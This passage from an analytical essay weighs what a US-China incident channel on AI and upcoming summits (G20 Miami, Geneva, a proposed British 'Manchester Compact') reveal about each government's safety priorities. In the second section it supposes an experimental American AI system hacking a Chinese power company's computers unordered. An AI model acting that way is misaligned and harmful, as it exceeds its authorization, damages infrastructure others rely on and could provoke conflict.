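An incident channel, however, brings governments little prestige after they announce it, because the public would not normally see the messages. If the two governments appoint people to run it and test it regularly, they probably want it for handling incidents, but leaving it unstaffed would make the positioning view much more plausible.

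### Why talking is not restraint

An agreement to talk is poor evidence that either government ranks safety above advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, and both kept building nuclear weapons for many years. They shared an interest in avoiding an accidental war, which is compatible with each wanting to be stronger than the other.

The same applies to AI. Suppose an experimental American system broke into a Chinese power company's computers without anyone ordering it to. Officials in Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick message could prevent retaliation, and Washington would want to be able to send it whether or not it was racing for the lead. A government would therefore agree to an incident channel in either case, so the likelihood ratio for such an agreement, calculated as before,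 is close to 1.

Mutual restraint would require more, such as both sides promising to delay any model that failed an agreed test. The planned exchange on testing before release comes closest to this in the dialogue, but a government can learn a rival's testing methods and still release whatever models it wants.

Using the channel would reveal more about each government's priorities than agreeing to it did. To warn China about a serious incident involving an American model, American officials would have to admit a failure to their main rival, and perhaps describe a weakness that Chinese hackers could exploit. Chinese officials would face the same problem with a Chinese model. A government that sent a warning before the other side had noticed anything would be giving up some advantage for the sake of shared safety. Even this would not prove that it wanted both countries to slow down, since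 it might only fear retaliation.

### The next tests

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the Group of Twenty (G20) summit in Miami. The most useful result for this question would be a joint description of the incident channel that names an office on each side and gives some definition of a serious incident. If the two governments again publish differing accounts of what they agreed, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI will look more like a talking point.

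Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. If the changed-ranking view is right, the Trump administration will decline a declaration that returns to severe risks and asks for restraint, while China will sign it. If the text-and-forum view is right, the United States will sign if the text stays voluntary and leaves out new UN bodies, even if it mentions catastrophic harm, and China will sign if Chinese experts help to design any tests. If the positioning view is right, both will sign almost any declaration that most others sign, unless one of them thinks a refusal would be popular at home.

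If the Swiss summit's declaration leaves out severe risks, as India's did, all three views are consistent with both governments signing, so observers will learn almost nothing about which view is right. The summit would be a much better test if the declaration addressed the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul and then abandoned.

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may provide a clearer test. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China are both full members of the G20, so China would not face a text that a smaller group had already settled without it, as it did in Seoul.

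The promise of human control will probably not show which view is right, because Xi has already called for it and Bessent says Trump supports it for major military action. The independent checks could be a better test. If China helped write the rules for them and still refused, it would be hard to blame the forum, and the most likely explanation would be that China did not want outsiders examining its models. If it accepted the checks, that would be better evidence of a concern for shared safety than its signatures in Paris and New Delhi.

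The version that would reveal the most about US priorities would leave the checks to national bodies such as CAISI and create no new international institution. The text-and-forum view predicts the Trump administration could sign this version. The changed-ranking view predicts it would refuse if the checks might delay American models. The positioning view predicts the British would have to make the checks optional before either government signed.

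The G20 usually works by consensus, which could hide which governments object to what. A government that dislikes a paragraph can insist on its removal and then approve the rest along with everyone else. Britain could avoid this by publishing the compact as a separate text for countries to sign individually, though fewer might sign.
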